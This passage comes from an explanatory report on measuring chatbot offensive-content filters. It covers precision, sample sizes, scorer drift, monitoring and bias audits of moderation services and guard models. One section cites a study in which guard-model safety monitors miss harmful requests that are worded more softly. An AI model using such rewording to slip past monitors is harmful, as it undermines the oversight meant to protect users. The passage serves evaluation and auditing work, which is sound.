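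The second set is necessary because the operator chose the threshold to perform well on the first. In the earlier example of a 1% cap, the operator chose a threshold that flagged ten of 1,000 harmless statements, but the true false positive rate could plausibly be between 0.55% and 1.8%. If the operator adjusts the threshold after seeing the test results, the test set becomes fitting data, and the next test needs new statements.

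Scorers can also behave differently on machine-written text. In the check described earlier, Gehman and colleagues agreed with Perspective less often on GPT-2's texts than on web documents. The gap was eight percentage points, but with 100 texts of each kind, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 18, so chance could explain it. The drop in correlation is harder to explain by chance.

### Precision when offensive text is rare

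Suppose a chatbot produces 100,000 statements, and 500 of them (0.5%) are offensive. A filter with 90% recall catches 450 of the offensive statements. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also flags 995 of the 99,500 acceptable statements. Only 450 of its 1,445 flags are correct, a precision of 31%.

With prevalence π, recall R and false positive rate F, the general formula is:

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

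The same filter has very different precision at different prevalences:

| Prevalence | Offensive statements flagged | Acceptable statements flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,000 | 500 | 99% |
| 5% | 4,500 | 950 | 83% |
| 0.5% | 450 | 995 | 31% |
| 0.05% | 45 | 1,000 | 4% |

A vendor who tests on a balanced benchmark could truthfully advertise the 99% precision in the first row. With the same recall, the filter would need a false positive rate of 0.05% to reach even 90% precision at a prevalence of 0.5%.

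A filter with 31% precision may still be worth running. Of the 98,555 statements it lets through, 50 are offensive, which cuts the offensive share from 0.5% to 0.05%. It withholds 995 acceptable statements to stop 450 offensive ones, so it does more good than harm if showing an offensive statement is more than 2.2 times as bad as withholding an acceptable one.

### How many labels a test needs

To show that a false positive rate is very low, an operator needs a lot of clean statements. If the true rate is F, the chance that n independent clean statements produce no flags is (1 − F)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives:

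n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3 / F

If the filter flags none of about 3,000 clean statements, the operator can be 95% confident that its false positive rate is below 0.1%, by the statistical rule of three. If it flags one, the operator needs about 4,740 statements to have the same confidence.

A good filter can easily fail such a small test. If its true rate is 0.05%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 statements without a flag. A test with 30,000 statements is fairer because the filter could flag up to 20 of them and still meet the standard of proof. The same filter would pass this larger test 92% of the time.

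These calculations assume that statements are independent, but those from the same response usually aren't. If each response contributes m statements whose errors have a correlation of ρ, the operator should divide the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 statements per response and a correlation of 0.1, 3,000 statements are equivalent to about 1,030 independent ones, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.29% instead of 0.1%. Taking one statement from each response avoids the problem.

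Recall is harder to measure because the accuracy of the estimate depends on how many offensive statements are in the sample. If a filter catches 90 of 100 offensive statements, the 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from 83% to 94%. If 0.5% of statements are offensive, raters would have to read about 20,000 random statements to find those 100.

### Sampling by score

An operator can use fewer labels by sampling more heavily from the score bands that matter most, then weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. Each labeled statement is weighted by the number of statements in its score band divided by the number labeled in that band. The table shows how this might work for the filter above, with a threshold of 0.7 and 3,000 labels.

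| Score | Statements | Labeled | Weight | Offensive among labeled | Estimated offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or above | 1,445 | 500 | 2.89 | 156 | 451 |
| 0.4 to 0.7 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 3.00 | 10 | 30 |
| Below 0.4 | 95,555 | 1,500 | 63.70 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted estimate of the filter's false positive rate is 1%. Without the weights, the estimate would be 12%, because 344 of the 2,834 acceptable statements in the sample scored above the threshold.

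The extra labels just below the threshold show the effect of lowering it. At 0.4, the filter would catch about 30 more offensive statements but also withhold about 2,970 more acceptable ones, which few operators would accept.

This sample is weak in the lowest band. The table implies a recall of 451 out of 481, or 94%, but only because the raters found nothing offensive among 1,500 low-scoring statements. By the rule of three, up to 0.2% of that band, or 191 statements, could be offensive, which could lower recall to 67%. One offensive statement among the 1,500 would have lowered the estimate to 83%.

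A bootstrap estimates a confidence interval by repeatedly redrawing the labeled statements at random and recalculating the result. If a score band has no offensive examples among its labeled statements, every redraw counts zero misses there, so the interval leaves out the uncertainty about that band. To reduce this uncertainty, the operator can label more low-scoring statements, or use a second scorer to split the band and label more of the statements it rates as more likely to be offensive. The operator then has to recalculate the weights for the smaller bands.

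### China's official sampling test

*Cybersecurity Technology* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), a national standard for generative AI services that took effect on November 1, 2025, prescribes a sampling test for generated text. The provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk and updates it at least once a month. People check the model's answers to at least 1,000 randomly chosen questions. The provider also uses keywords, classifiers or similar tools to check answers to at least 1,000 questions. In each check, at least 90% of the answers must contain none of the risks.

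The test covers ethnic and gender discrimination, but also subversion of state power and disclosure of trade secrets, so a pass is weak evidence about offensiveness in particular. It also applies to the model's direct output, before any further processing. To evaluate a filter, an operator could run the same questions with and without it.

The standard compares the sample's result directly with 90% and adds no margin for chance. A model that gives acceptable answers 89% of the time would pass a check of 1,000 answers about one time in six. To be 95% confident that the true rate is above 90%, a provider would need about 916 of the 1,000 answers to be acceptable.

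A separate part of the test checks whether the model is too cautious. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse and at most 5% of a sample it should answer, with at least 300 questions in each sample. The Standardization Administration of China also requires providers to have a procedure for repeating their safety assessment after important model updates.

### RealToxicityPrompts

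For several years, the best-known test of offensive output was RealToxicityPrompts, which Gehman and colleagues released in 2020. They took sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Because toxic text is rare online, they chose 25,000 sentences from each quarter of Perspective's toxicity scale. They cut each sentence in half to get a prompt and a continuation, and scored both halves. About 22,000 prompts scored at least 0.5 and were labeled toxic, and the other 77,000 were labeled non-toxic.

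In the test, a language model writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, and Perspective scores each one. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among the 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or more.

Suppose there are two prompts with three continuations each. The first prompt's continuations score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, and the second's score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4. The expected maximum toxicity is the average of 0.7 and 0.4, or 0.55. The toxicity probability is 50%, because one of the two prompts had a continuation that scored above the threshold, even though only one of the six continuations did.

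On the non-toxic prompts, GPT-2 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 48%. GPT-3, a far larger model, did no better, at 0.52 and 50%. On toxic prompts, both models had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.75 and a toxicity probability of nearly 90%.

These measures describe the worst of many attempts, so they rise with the number of attempts. When GPT-2 wrote without a prompt, its expected maximum toxicity was 0.44 over 25 texts and 0.65 over 100. If every prompt carried the same risk, GPT-2 would reach a toxicity probability of 48% with only 2.6% of its continuations toxic, since 1 − 0.974^25 is 0.48. The true average was probably higher than 2.6%, because some prompts were riskier than others. An operator who wants to know how often users will see offensive text needs the rate per response. The operator also needs to measure it on ordinary requests, because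 the sampling for RealToxicityPrompts favored toxic sentences and neither measure corrects for that.

### When the scorer changes

Researchers kept comparing new models with published results from RealToxicityPrompts, although Jigsaw was updating Perspective in the meantime. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored the dataset in February 2023. They report that the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%, though their counts fell from 21,744 to 11,676, which is 46%. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way.

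The effect on a filter with a threshold of 0.75 would have been even larger. The original dataset had 25,000 sentences with scores of 0.75 or more, but the newer version of Perspective gave only 5,228 sentences scores that high. The filter would have stopped flagging about four fifths of what it used to flag.

Many of the new scores were better. The score for "Semen Padang Football Club is an Indonesian professional football club" dropped from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for "Are you developing an IoT product" dropped from 0.78 to 0.02. Scores for several prompts with unusual compound swear words rose from below 0.25 to above 0.5. But an operator still has to choose a new threshold, because the old one was set for the old scores.

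The update also changed comparisons between models. HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a public benchmark, used 1,000 of the prompts and ranked 37 models mainly by the share of their continuations that scored as toxic. It kept each model's original scores as it added new models, so the ranking mixed results from different versions of Perspective. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the saved texts in April 2023, when HELM was less than six months old. The toxic share changed for 13 models, causing 24 changes in rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd, although its toxic share fell only from 10.7% to 9.0%, because the models' scores were so close that a small change could move one past many others.

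Differences in procedure made some comparisons unreliable even when the scores were identical. HELM collected five continuations per prompt instead of 25, and its default settings could make some models write the same text five times. It counted identical toxic texts once but still divided by five, so a model that repeated one toxic sentence five times would get a toxic share of 20% instead of 100%.

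Research on reducing toxicity had the same problem. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the saved output of UDDIA, a method published only months earlier, its expected maximum toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. UDDIA's developers had copied the scores of competing methods from an older paper, and UDDIA looked worse relative to those methods after the rescoring. Rescoring only part of the data can also mislead. Models looked less toxic when the researchers updated the continuations' scores but kept the old division of prompts into toxic and non-toxic, probably because the "toxic" group still included thousands of harmless prompts like the one about the football club.

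### The same threshold on different users

A threshold can stop working even if the scorer doesn't change. In an appendix to *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (September 2026), Karne set thresholds for seven monitors, including four guard models, so that each flagged 1% of 10,000 benign opening messages from WildChat. Karne then built a second collection from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another set of real chatbot conversations, using the same rules to exclude toxic, overlong and duplicate messages. The monitors flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of the second collection.

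English messages made up 46% of the first collection and 79% of the second, and 28% of the messages in the second contained markers where someone had removed personal information. Nobody labeled the messages individually, so some of the additional flags may have been correct. The messages also came from users, so the gap could be larger or smaller for chatbot responses.

Thresholds set to flag 1% of the second collection, LMSYS, were so high that the monitors flagged only 0.2% to 0.5% of WildChat and missed more harmful requests. Karne had 344 requests that a chatbot refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded more softly. WildGuard missed 177 of the softer versions with the WildChat threshold and 258 with the LMSYS threshold. Qwen3Guard's misses rose from 245 to 330.

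In the example with 100,000 statements, if the false positive rate rose from 1% to 3.6%, the filter would wrongly flag 3,582 statements instead of 995. Precision would fall from 31% to 11%, even if recall stayed at 90%. An operator who adds a new country, age group or kind of task should therefore test the filter separately on that traffic, just as auditors do for different groups and dialects.

### When the scorer measures something else

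A new threshold helps when the scores are too high or too low, but not when they rank the wrong texts highest, as in the six-sentence example. If the scores were unrelated to the operator's definition, the filter would flag equal shares of offensive and acceptable statements at every threshold, and its precision would equal the prevalence of offensive statements.

A real example is the test on tweets by members of Congress mentioned in the first section, which Hartmann and colleagues cite from a 2025 article by Gervais, Dye and Chin. The highest F1 in that test was 0.33. At that F1, a filter that caught 80% of the uncivil tweets would have a precision of about 21%, and one that caught half would have a precision of about 25%.

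F1 can also be low because offensive statements are rare. The filter with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate ranks statements well, but its F1 is only 0.46 when 0.5% of statements are offensive. An F1 of 0.33 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a scorer measures the wrong thing. Prevalence doesn't affect the ROC curve, so an operator can use the curve to check whether the low F1 comes from rarity or from the scorer. If recall is barely higher than the false positive rate at every threshold, the operator needs a different scorer or, with a guard model that accepts written policies, a different prompt.

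Hartmann and colleagues attribute the poor result to the difference between toxicity and incivility. This is plausible, because a politician can accuse an opponent of treason in polite language. They also cite a 2022 study that found Perspective could detect antisemitism only at a very basic level. In both cases, researchers could see the problem because they had human labels. Researchers who only apply the toxicity score to a new subject and pick a cutoff have no way to notice it.

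### Monitoring after launch

The first precaution is to pin the version, which means running a fixed copy of the scorer. Perspective's users couldn't do this because they couldn't request an older model. Jigsaw announced some updates in an online group but said it couldn't announce them all. Hartmann and colleagues warn that OpenAI's moderation service has a similar weakness, because the name "omni-moderation-latest" can refer to a different model after an update. An operator who downloads an open guard model can keep the same copy indefinitely. The policy in the prompt also needs a version number, since editing a sentence can change the scores as much as retraining the model.

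Hartmann and colleagues cite the lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used program for testing language models, as a good example of how to record changes. Each test has a version number. When contributors make a change that affects results, they raise the number and record the date and a description of the change. The equivalent record for a filter would include the scorer, prompt, threshold and chatbot version used for each decision.

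If the vendor controls the scorer, the operator can detect changes by regularly rescoring a fixed collection of texts, called a control set. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that maintainers of public benchmarks rescore a control set whenever someone adds a model, and rescore all the earlier models if the control set's results have changed. A filter's control set should include many texts that score near the threshold, where a small change in score can reverse a decision.

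Some variation occurs even without an update. Karne found that gpt-oss-safeguard's threshold was so close to 1 that numerical noise could decide the verdict, and between 17% and 25% of its verdicts changed from one run to the next. Operators should score the control set several times at the start to learn how much variation is normal.

To look for changes in the chatbot or its users, the operator can track how many statements the filter flags each day. A control set can't reveal these changes because its texts stay the same. If the filter normally flags 1,445 of 100,000 statements, and statements are flagged independently, the daily count has a standard deviation of about 38, so a count below 1,330 or above 1,560 is worth investigating. Statements from the same response tend to get flagged together, so the normal range may be wider in practice.

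The daily number of flags can also stay the same while the filter gets worse. If correct flags fell from 450 to 225 and false positives rose from 995 to 1,220, the total would still be 1,445, but precision would have halved. Only fresh labels can reveal this. They can also reveal changes in meaning, such as an ordinary word becoming a coded slur while it is still classified as harmless by the scorer and in the old labels.

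Before switching to a new version, the operator can run it alongside the old one without letting it block anything. Comparing the two takes few labels because they make the same errors on statements where they agree. If the versions disagree on 300 of 100,000 statements, raters need to label only those 300 to find out how many more offensive statements the new version catches and how many more acceptable ones it flags. Measuring either version's recall still requires labeling a sample that includes statements both versions let through.

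## How bias is measured and what audits have found

A filter with a low overall false positive rate can still wrongly flag text by or about some groups of people much more often than other text. Audits look for this bias by testing each kind of statement separately.

Bias can depend on who the text mentions, who is speaking or which language it is in. In each case, the filter may withhold too much harmless text (over-flagging) or let too much offensive text through (under-protection).

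| Bias depends on | Example of over-flagging | Example of under-protection |
|---|---|---|
| who the text mentions | flagging "I am a gay man" | missing a veiled insult about disabled people |
| who is speaking | flagging a harmless sentence in a dialect | missing a threat phrased in a dialect |
| the language | flagging a harmless sentence in German but not in English | missing an insult in Burmese |

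The speaker matters even when a chatbot writes the text. A user may write in African American English, a variety with its own consistent grammar, and the chatbot may reply in the same variety. A user may also ask the chatbot to edit a post containing a reclaimed slur.

### Measures of bias

The most direct measures compare error rates at the threshold the filter actually uses:

false positive gap = false positive rate for the group − false positive rate for other text

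recall gap = recall for other text − recall for the group

A positive gap in the false positive rate means the filter over-flags text about the group, and a positive gap in recall means it catches a smaller share of the offensive text about the group. Measuring either gap requires labeled statements.

Auditors who don't have labels showing which texts are offensive sometimes compare how often a filter flags each group's text, which can be misleading. If 90% of the test statements about Muslims are hateful and 50% of those about Christians are, a perfect filter's flag rates will differ by 40 percentage points. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), a study of when chatbots refuse requests, warns about the same problem, because some groups appear more often in the toxic part of a benchmark than in the harmless part.

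Other measures don't depend on a threshold. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019), Borkan, Dixon and colleagues proposed three versions of the area under the ROC curve (AUC). They differ in which offensive statements they compare with which acceptable ones:

| Measure | Offensive statements | Acceptable statements | What a low value suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | mention the group | mention the group | poor ranking of text about the group |
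| BPSN AUC | don't mention the group | mention the group | over-flagging |
| BNSP AUC | mention the group | don't mention the group | under-protection |

BPSN stands for "background positive, subgroup negative," and BNSP for "background negative, subgroup positive." "Positive" means offensive, and the background is all text that doesn't mention the group.

All three can be perfect even if the filter's threshold treats the group badly. Here are invented scores for 16 statements:

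| Statements | Scores |
|---|---|
| Acceptable, group not mentioned | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 |
| Acceptable, group mentioned | 0.35, 0.50, 0.72, 0.75 |
| Offensive, group not mentioned | 0.80, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 |
| Offensive, group mentioned | 0.81, 0.86, 0.91, 0.94 |

Every offensive statement scores higher than every acceptable one, so all three AUCs equal 1. But with a threshold of 0.7, the filter flags half of the acceptable statements about the group and none of the other acceptable statements. A threshold of 0.78 would classify all 16 statements correctly. Borkan and colleagues also proposed a measure that detects this kind of shift by comparing the scores of acceptable statements about the group with those of other acceptable statements. Here, the statement about the group scores higher in 15 of 16 pairs, compared with about half for an unbiased scorer.

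Auditors can also change one identity term in a sentence and compare the scores, as with "Being gay is great" and "Being straight is great." This doesn't require labels, because the two sentences should get about the same score. But the size of the difference alone doesn't show whether the filter's decision changes. With a threshold of 0.7, a rise from 0.10 to 0.30 doesn't change the decision, while a smaller rise from 0.69 to 0.71 gets the sentence flagged.

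Functional tests check how a scorer handles specific kinds of text. The best known, HateCheck (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021), has 3,728 short test cases divided among 29 tests. Eighteen contain hate, such as threats and slurs, and eleven contain harmless text that resembles hate, such as reclaimed slurs and replies that quote a hateful remark to condemn it. A scorer can do well on average and still fail nearly every case in one test, so operators can use the results of each test to find what to fix.

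### Early findings on identity terms and dialect

Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw were among the first to measure this kind of bias. Their 2018 paper, *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, examined a classifier trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments, so the classifier learned to treat the word as a sign of toxicity. It gave high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man."

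Dixon and colleagues tested for bias by filling sentence templates with different identity terms, producing about 77,000 examples, half of them toxic. Each term appeared in the same sentences, so any difference in scores had to come from the term.

Two studies in 2019 found a similar problem with dialect. In one, *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues found that raters in widely used collections of labeled tweets had marked tweets with features of African American English as toxic more often than other tweets. Classifiers trained on those labels learned the same pattern. One trained on Davidson and colleagues' tweets wrongly labeled 46% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in English associated with white users.

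Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained five classifiers, each on a different collection of tweets. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of this research, all five rated tweets in African American English as abusive substantially more often than tweets in Standard American English. The review also describes a 2021 study in which Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes scored tweets by prominent American drag queens. Drag queens often use mock insults with each other, and many of their accounts got higher toxicity scores than those of white nationalists, who can express hatred politely.

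These findings raised the question of whether the researchers had identified dialect correctly. Sap, Card and colleagues used a program to estimate it from word choice, so their "African American English" tweets could have differed from the others in subject or amount of swearing. They also tested tweets by people who had identified themselves as African American and again found a bias, with classifiers up to twice as likely to label these tweets offensive. This makes it less likely that the dialect program caused the result, but the two sets of tweets still differed in content.

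Sap, Card and colleagues also found that the labels depended on what raters knew and what they were asked. Raters who were told a tweet's likely dialect were significantly less likely to call it offensive. Raters were also more likely to say that a tweet could offend someone than that it offended them. The experiment doesn't show which labels are right, because raters told the dialect may understand a phrase better or may hesitate to criticize anything written in it. A later study, described above, found that people who endorsed racist beliefs more strongly were more likely to rate African American English as toxic.

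### An audit of five commercial services

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) examined whether commercial moderation services have the same problems. The audit, which came before Hartmann's review of Perspective, used more than five million queries to test Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation service and Perspective. The researchers ran the main tests in spring 2024 and got consistent results when they repeated them that summer.

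The audit used four collections of labeled text. Civil Comments contains fairly long comments, and HateXplain contains shorter posts with explicit hate. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) focuses on stereotypes and implied insults. ToxiGen consists mostly of machine-written statements about groups, many of them hateful without slurs, so it is the closest of the four to a chatbot's output.

For each service, the researchers chose the categories that best matched each collection's labels and used the highest score among them. They don't state the threshold behind their main error rates, though they used 0.5 in a later analysis of individual words. In this table, the first number in each cell is the false positive rate and the second is the share of hateful texts missed:

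| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8% / 8% | 44% / 20% | 13% / 25% | 7% / 52% |
| Google | 58% / 2% | 77% / 4% | 50% / 22% | 39% / 36% |
| Microsoft | 20% / 28% | 61% / 10% | 32% / 42% | 16% / 64% |
| OpenAI | 17% / 26% | 41% / 9% | 9% / 53% | 6% / 33% |
| Perspective | 3% / 21% | 42% / 21% | 22% / 55% | 1% / 75% |

The 33% miss rate reported for OpenAI's service on ToxiGen is doubtful, because the published accuracy of 70.3% and false positive rate of 5.6% would imply that the service missed about 54% of the hateful texts.

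The services generally flagged too much harmless text in HateXplain and missed more hateful text in SBIC and ToxiGen, where the hate is less explicit. Some of the errors came from the thresholds. Perspective missed three quarters of ToxiGen's hateful statements, but its AUC was 0.83, so a lower threshold would have caught many more. Google's AUC on HateXplain was 0.52, barely better than chance, so no threshold would have worked well.

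Hartmann and colleagues also compared how the services handled text about eight groups: Asian, Black, Latino, Jewish and Muslim people, women, LGBTQ people and people with disabilities. The services tended to over-flag text about Black and LGBTQ people, and most of them often missed hate against people with disabilities. Microsoft's service was especially likely to miss hate against Asian and Latino people. Google's service had the most extreme result, with a false positive rate that reached 99% on ToxiGen. Of 400 statements about Jewish people, half of them harmless, it flagged 385.

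For most group comparisons, the audit used pinned AUC, an earlier measure from Dixon and colleagues. Pinned AUC is the AUC on a mixture of texts, half about the group and half drawn at random from the whole collection. The group that a service handled worst by this measure depended on the collection. OpenAI's service scored 0.72 for text about LGBTQ people on Civil Comments, its lowest score for any group there, but 0.95 on HateXplain, its highest.

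The researchers then swapped identity terms in 25,738 pairs of template sentences and 9,190 pairs of real posts. They used 34 terms for the eight groups and compared each with a term for a dominant group, such as "Christian" for "Muslim." Averaged over the five services, "Being Muslim is fun" scored 0.42 and "Being Christian is fun" scored 0.36, so a filter with a threshold of 0.4 would flag only the first. Terms for LGBTQ people raised scores most consistently, in every service and in both sets of sentences. The word "gay" raised them by 0.24 on average, and "LGBTQ+" by 0.05.

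Not every minority term raised the score. Sentences about Latino people often scored lower than the same sentences about white people, which may help explain why the services missed hate against Latino people. Identity terms changed the scores of harmless sentences more than those of hateful ones, probably because other words had already pushed the hateful sentences' scores close to the maximum.

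To find out why the services made mistakes, Hartmann and colleagues hid words in misclassified texts and measured how the scores changed. Words such as "gay," "jews" and "islam" contributed to false positives, while cheerful words such as "lucky," "health" and "brave" contributed to misses. Two of the researchers then sorted a sample of 928 false positives and 1,086 misses by their likely cause:

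| Likely cause | Type of error | Share of errors, lowest to highest service |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral mention of a group | false positive | 6% (Perspective) to 27% (Microsoft) |
| Description of a hateful event or topic | false positive | 9% (Microsoft) to 35% (Google) |
| Counter-speech | false positive | 6% (OpenAI) to 9% (Amazon, Google, Perspective) |
| Reclaimed slur | false positive | 0% (Google, Perspective) to 10% (OpenAI) |
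| Implicit hate | miss | 19% (OpenAI) to 28% (Microsoft) |
| Unfamiliar or indirect name for the group | miss | 8% (Google, Perspective) to 15% (Amazon) |

These figures are shares of each service's errors, not error rates. Perspective's 0% for reclaimed slurs doesn't mean it handled them well, because the sample may have contained few examples or the researchers may have put them in another category, such as slurs used without hate. Perspective did poorly on reclaimed slurs in HateCheck, which tests them directly, and also on negated insults and counter-speech (text that opposes hate, often by quoting it).

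### Why two audits ranked OpenAI and Google differently

In *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, Achara and Chhabra (2025) tested OpenAI, Perspective, Google and Clarifai, another commercial service, on public comments that Jigsaw had released with labels for the groups mentioned. OpenAI had the largest gaps between groups. Its flag rate for comments mentioning heterosexual people differed by 13 percentage points from its rate for comments mentioning other sexual orientations. Google's gaps were close to zero. For OpenAI and Google, this is almost the opposite of what Hartmann and colleagues found with identity swaps, where OpenAI's service seemed the least biased.

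Much of the difference comes from how bias was measured. Achara and Chhabra compared flag rates, not error rates, so OpenAI's gap could partly reflect real differences in how many comments were hateful. Google's service flagged text if any of 16 categories, including topics such as health and religion, scored 0.5 or more, and it flagged far more comments than the others. A filter that flags nearly everything has almost no gap between groups, even though it works badly for all of them.

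Achara and Chhabra's test of a higher threshold supports this explanation. When they raised it from 0.5 to 0.7, Perspective's gaps narrowed and Google's widened. Google's service probably flagged fewer comments at 0.7, which would allow larger differences between groups.

### Audits of guard models

Audits of guard models from 2025 and 2026 have found many of the same biases. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran three guards on English web sentences that mentioned a gender or a place of origin. They analyzed flag rates for sentences that at least one training-data filter had already flagged.

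| Guard | Mentions of cisgender people | Mentions of transgender people | Mentions of men | Mentions of women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

The guards come from developers on different continents, so the pattern isn't limited to one company's policy. But the table doesn't show how many of these flags were mistakes. Web pages that mention transgender people or women may include more pornography, which all three guards are supposed to flag. A simple list of sexual words produced similar gaps and flagged 76.8% of the sentences about transgender people and 48.5% of those about cisgender people.

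Llama Guard 3 flagged 95.9% of sentences mentioning Central America or people from it, compared with 26.2% for other regions. But 99.3% of the Central America sentences contained a word from the list of sexual words, so Llama Guard 3 may have flagged them for sexual content rather than for mentioning the region.

Two linguistics students reviewed 500 of the sentences and would have kept 91.3% of those that the guards flagged. However, Stranisci and colleagues chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed. They also asked the students whether to remove the text from training data, and people may tolerate a sentence there that they wouldn't want a chatbot to write.

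*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested moderation systems on 300 social media posts, each containing one of three slurs: the n-word, a slur against gay men or a slur against women. At least five members of the affected community had judged whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory, and by majority judgment about 59% of the posts were reclaimed. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use. Llama Guard 3 also flagged many, especially of the n-word and the slur against gay men. Agreement with the human labels was low for all the systems tested and lowest for the n-word, where it was usually worse than chance.

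WildGuard was designed for conversations with a chatbot, and the researchers gave it the posts as if they were users' requests, so its results may exaggerate the problem. The human raters also had an advantage because they were told to assume that the author belonged to the group. A filter usually lacks this information, unless the user mentioned it earlier and the filter's input includes that text.

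Guard models can also fail to protect groups from insults that take the form of stereotypes. *Evaluating LLMs for Demographic-Targeted Social Bias Detection* (2025) found that Llama Guard 3 detected hateful and toxic text well, especially machine-written text, but detected stereotypes poorly. This matters for chatbots because they may repeat stereotypes politely.

Few audits use a chatbot's ordinary output. In one described by Hartmann and colleagues, Mahomed and others had GPT models write 3,309 synopses of 100 popular American television shows. OpenAI's moderation service flagged a substantial share of them, more in some genres than others. A filter can therefore block a harmless summary because of the show's plot.

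### Newer evidence on dialect

Dialect bias persists in newer systems, though some audits measure it better than others. *How AI Fails* (2025) scored 10,000 texts in African American English and 10,000 in Standard American English with Unitary's toxic-bert classifier. The average toxicity score was 0.279 for the African American English texts and 0.148 for the Standard American English texts. The two collections contained different texts, so some of the gap could come from differences in subject or swearing.

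Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, avoided this problem by writing each of 20 messages in both dialects with the same meaning. Nineteen general-purpose language models labeled each message as toxic or not. Eighteen labeled the African American English version toxic more often, and the average difference was 9 percentage points. All 19 also labeled that version angry more often, by an average of 15 points. An operator who uses a general-purpose model as a scorer could introduce this bias without training the model on any biased labels.

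In a separate test, Törnberg changed only the names in short biographies. Names associated with Black people made 18 of the models more likely to call a person aggressive, but by only about one percentage point on average. The tests used different texts and questions, so their results can't be compared exactly. Still, checking a scorer only by swapping names could miss a much larger dialect bias.

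Dialect can also make a filter too lenient. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested the text filters of image generators on five varieties of English: African American, Chicano, Indian, Jamaican and Singaporean. One filter over-flagged harmless requests in dialect, while OpenAI's moderation service missed harmful requests in dialect that it was more likely to catch in standard English. An audit that measures only false positives would not detect the second problem.

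### Differences between languages

Most audits use English, so much less is known about other languages. Hartmann and colleagues mention two exceptions, a 2021 study by Ghosh and others that included Hindi and another on Arabic. They say studies of other languages often find worse performance than in English.

In the study discussed earlier, Nogara and colleagues found that Perspective gave German text higher toxicity scores than text in other languages, even when the texts were translations of each other. With the same threshold, a filter would have flagged about four times as many tweets in German as in their English translations. The study first appeared in 2023, and a journal or conference version followed in 2025.

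Tasawong and colleagues compared scorers on responses in English and in seven Southeast Asian languages. For the general safety part of their benchmark, professional translators edited machine translations of English texts, so the responses had nearly the same content in every language. The table shows average precision:

| Scorer | English responses | Southeast Asian responses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.88 |
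| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.78 | 0.77 |

Across all 20 models tested, the average drop was 5.7 percentage points, and performance was worst in Tamil and Burmese. ShieldGemma 9B had the smallest gap in the table, but mainly because it did poorly in English too. Average precision doesn't depend on a threshold, so a uniform shift in scores like the one in German doesn't change it.

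Translating text into English doesn't solve every problem. Another part of the benchmark contains responses that GPT-4o wrote about local customs and taboos. Llama Guard 3 8B had an average precision of only 0.67 on them in English and 0.65 in the local languages. Average precision is affected by the share of harmful responses, which differs between the two parts, but the small gap between languages suggests that the guard had trouble with the cultural content itself.

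### Limits of audits

Template sentences make it easy to isolate the effect of one word, but they don't resemble most real text. The ones Hartmann and colleagues used averaged five words. Real posts avoid this problem, but swapping a term in one can change its meaning. For example, replacing "transsexual" with "straight" in an insult about someone's identity produces a sentence that few people would write, and a lower score for it may be correct. Törnberg's 20 pairs of matched messages keep the same meaning, but they are too few to represent a whole dialect.

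Labels can also be wrong or disputed. When Hartmann and colleagues reviewed Perspective's apparent false positives, they considered 13% hateful and were unsure about another 11%, so nearly a quarter may have been correct flags. If raters mislabel text about one group more often than text about others, an audit can find a bias that doesn't exist or miss one that does. The result also depends on how the auditors handle disagreement between raters.

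Error rates are uncertain for groups that appear in few texts. Hartmann and colleagues had only 130 texts about Latino people in Civil Comments, half of them harmless. If a service wrongly flags 5 of 65 harmless texts, its false positive rate is 8%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 17%. An audit of eight groups, five services and four collections also makes so many comparisons that some large gaps will appear by chance.

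The problem is worse for people who belong to more than one group. Achara and Chhabra found that the gap in OpenAI's flag rates between ethnic groups was 5 percentage points overall but 10 points among comments that also mentioned gender. Testing each group separately can hide such differences, but testing every combination leaves very few examples of each.

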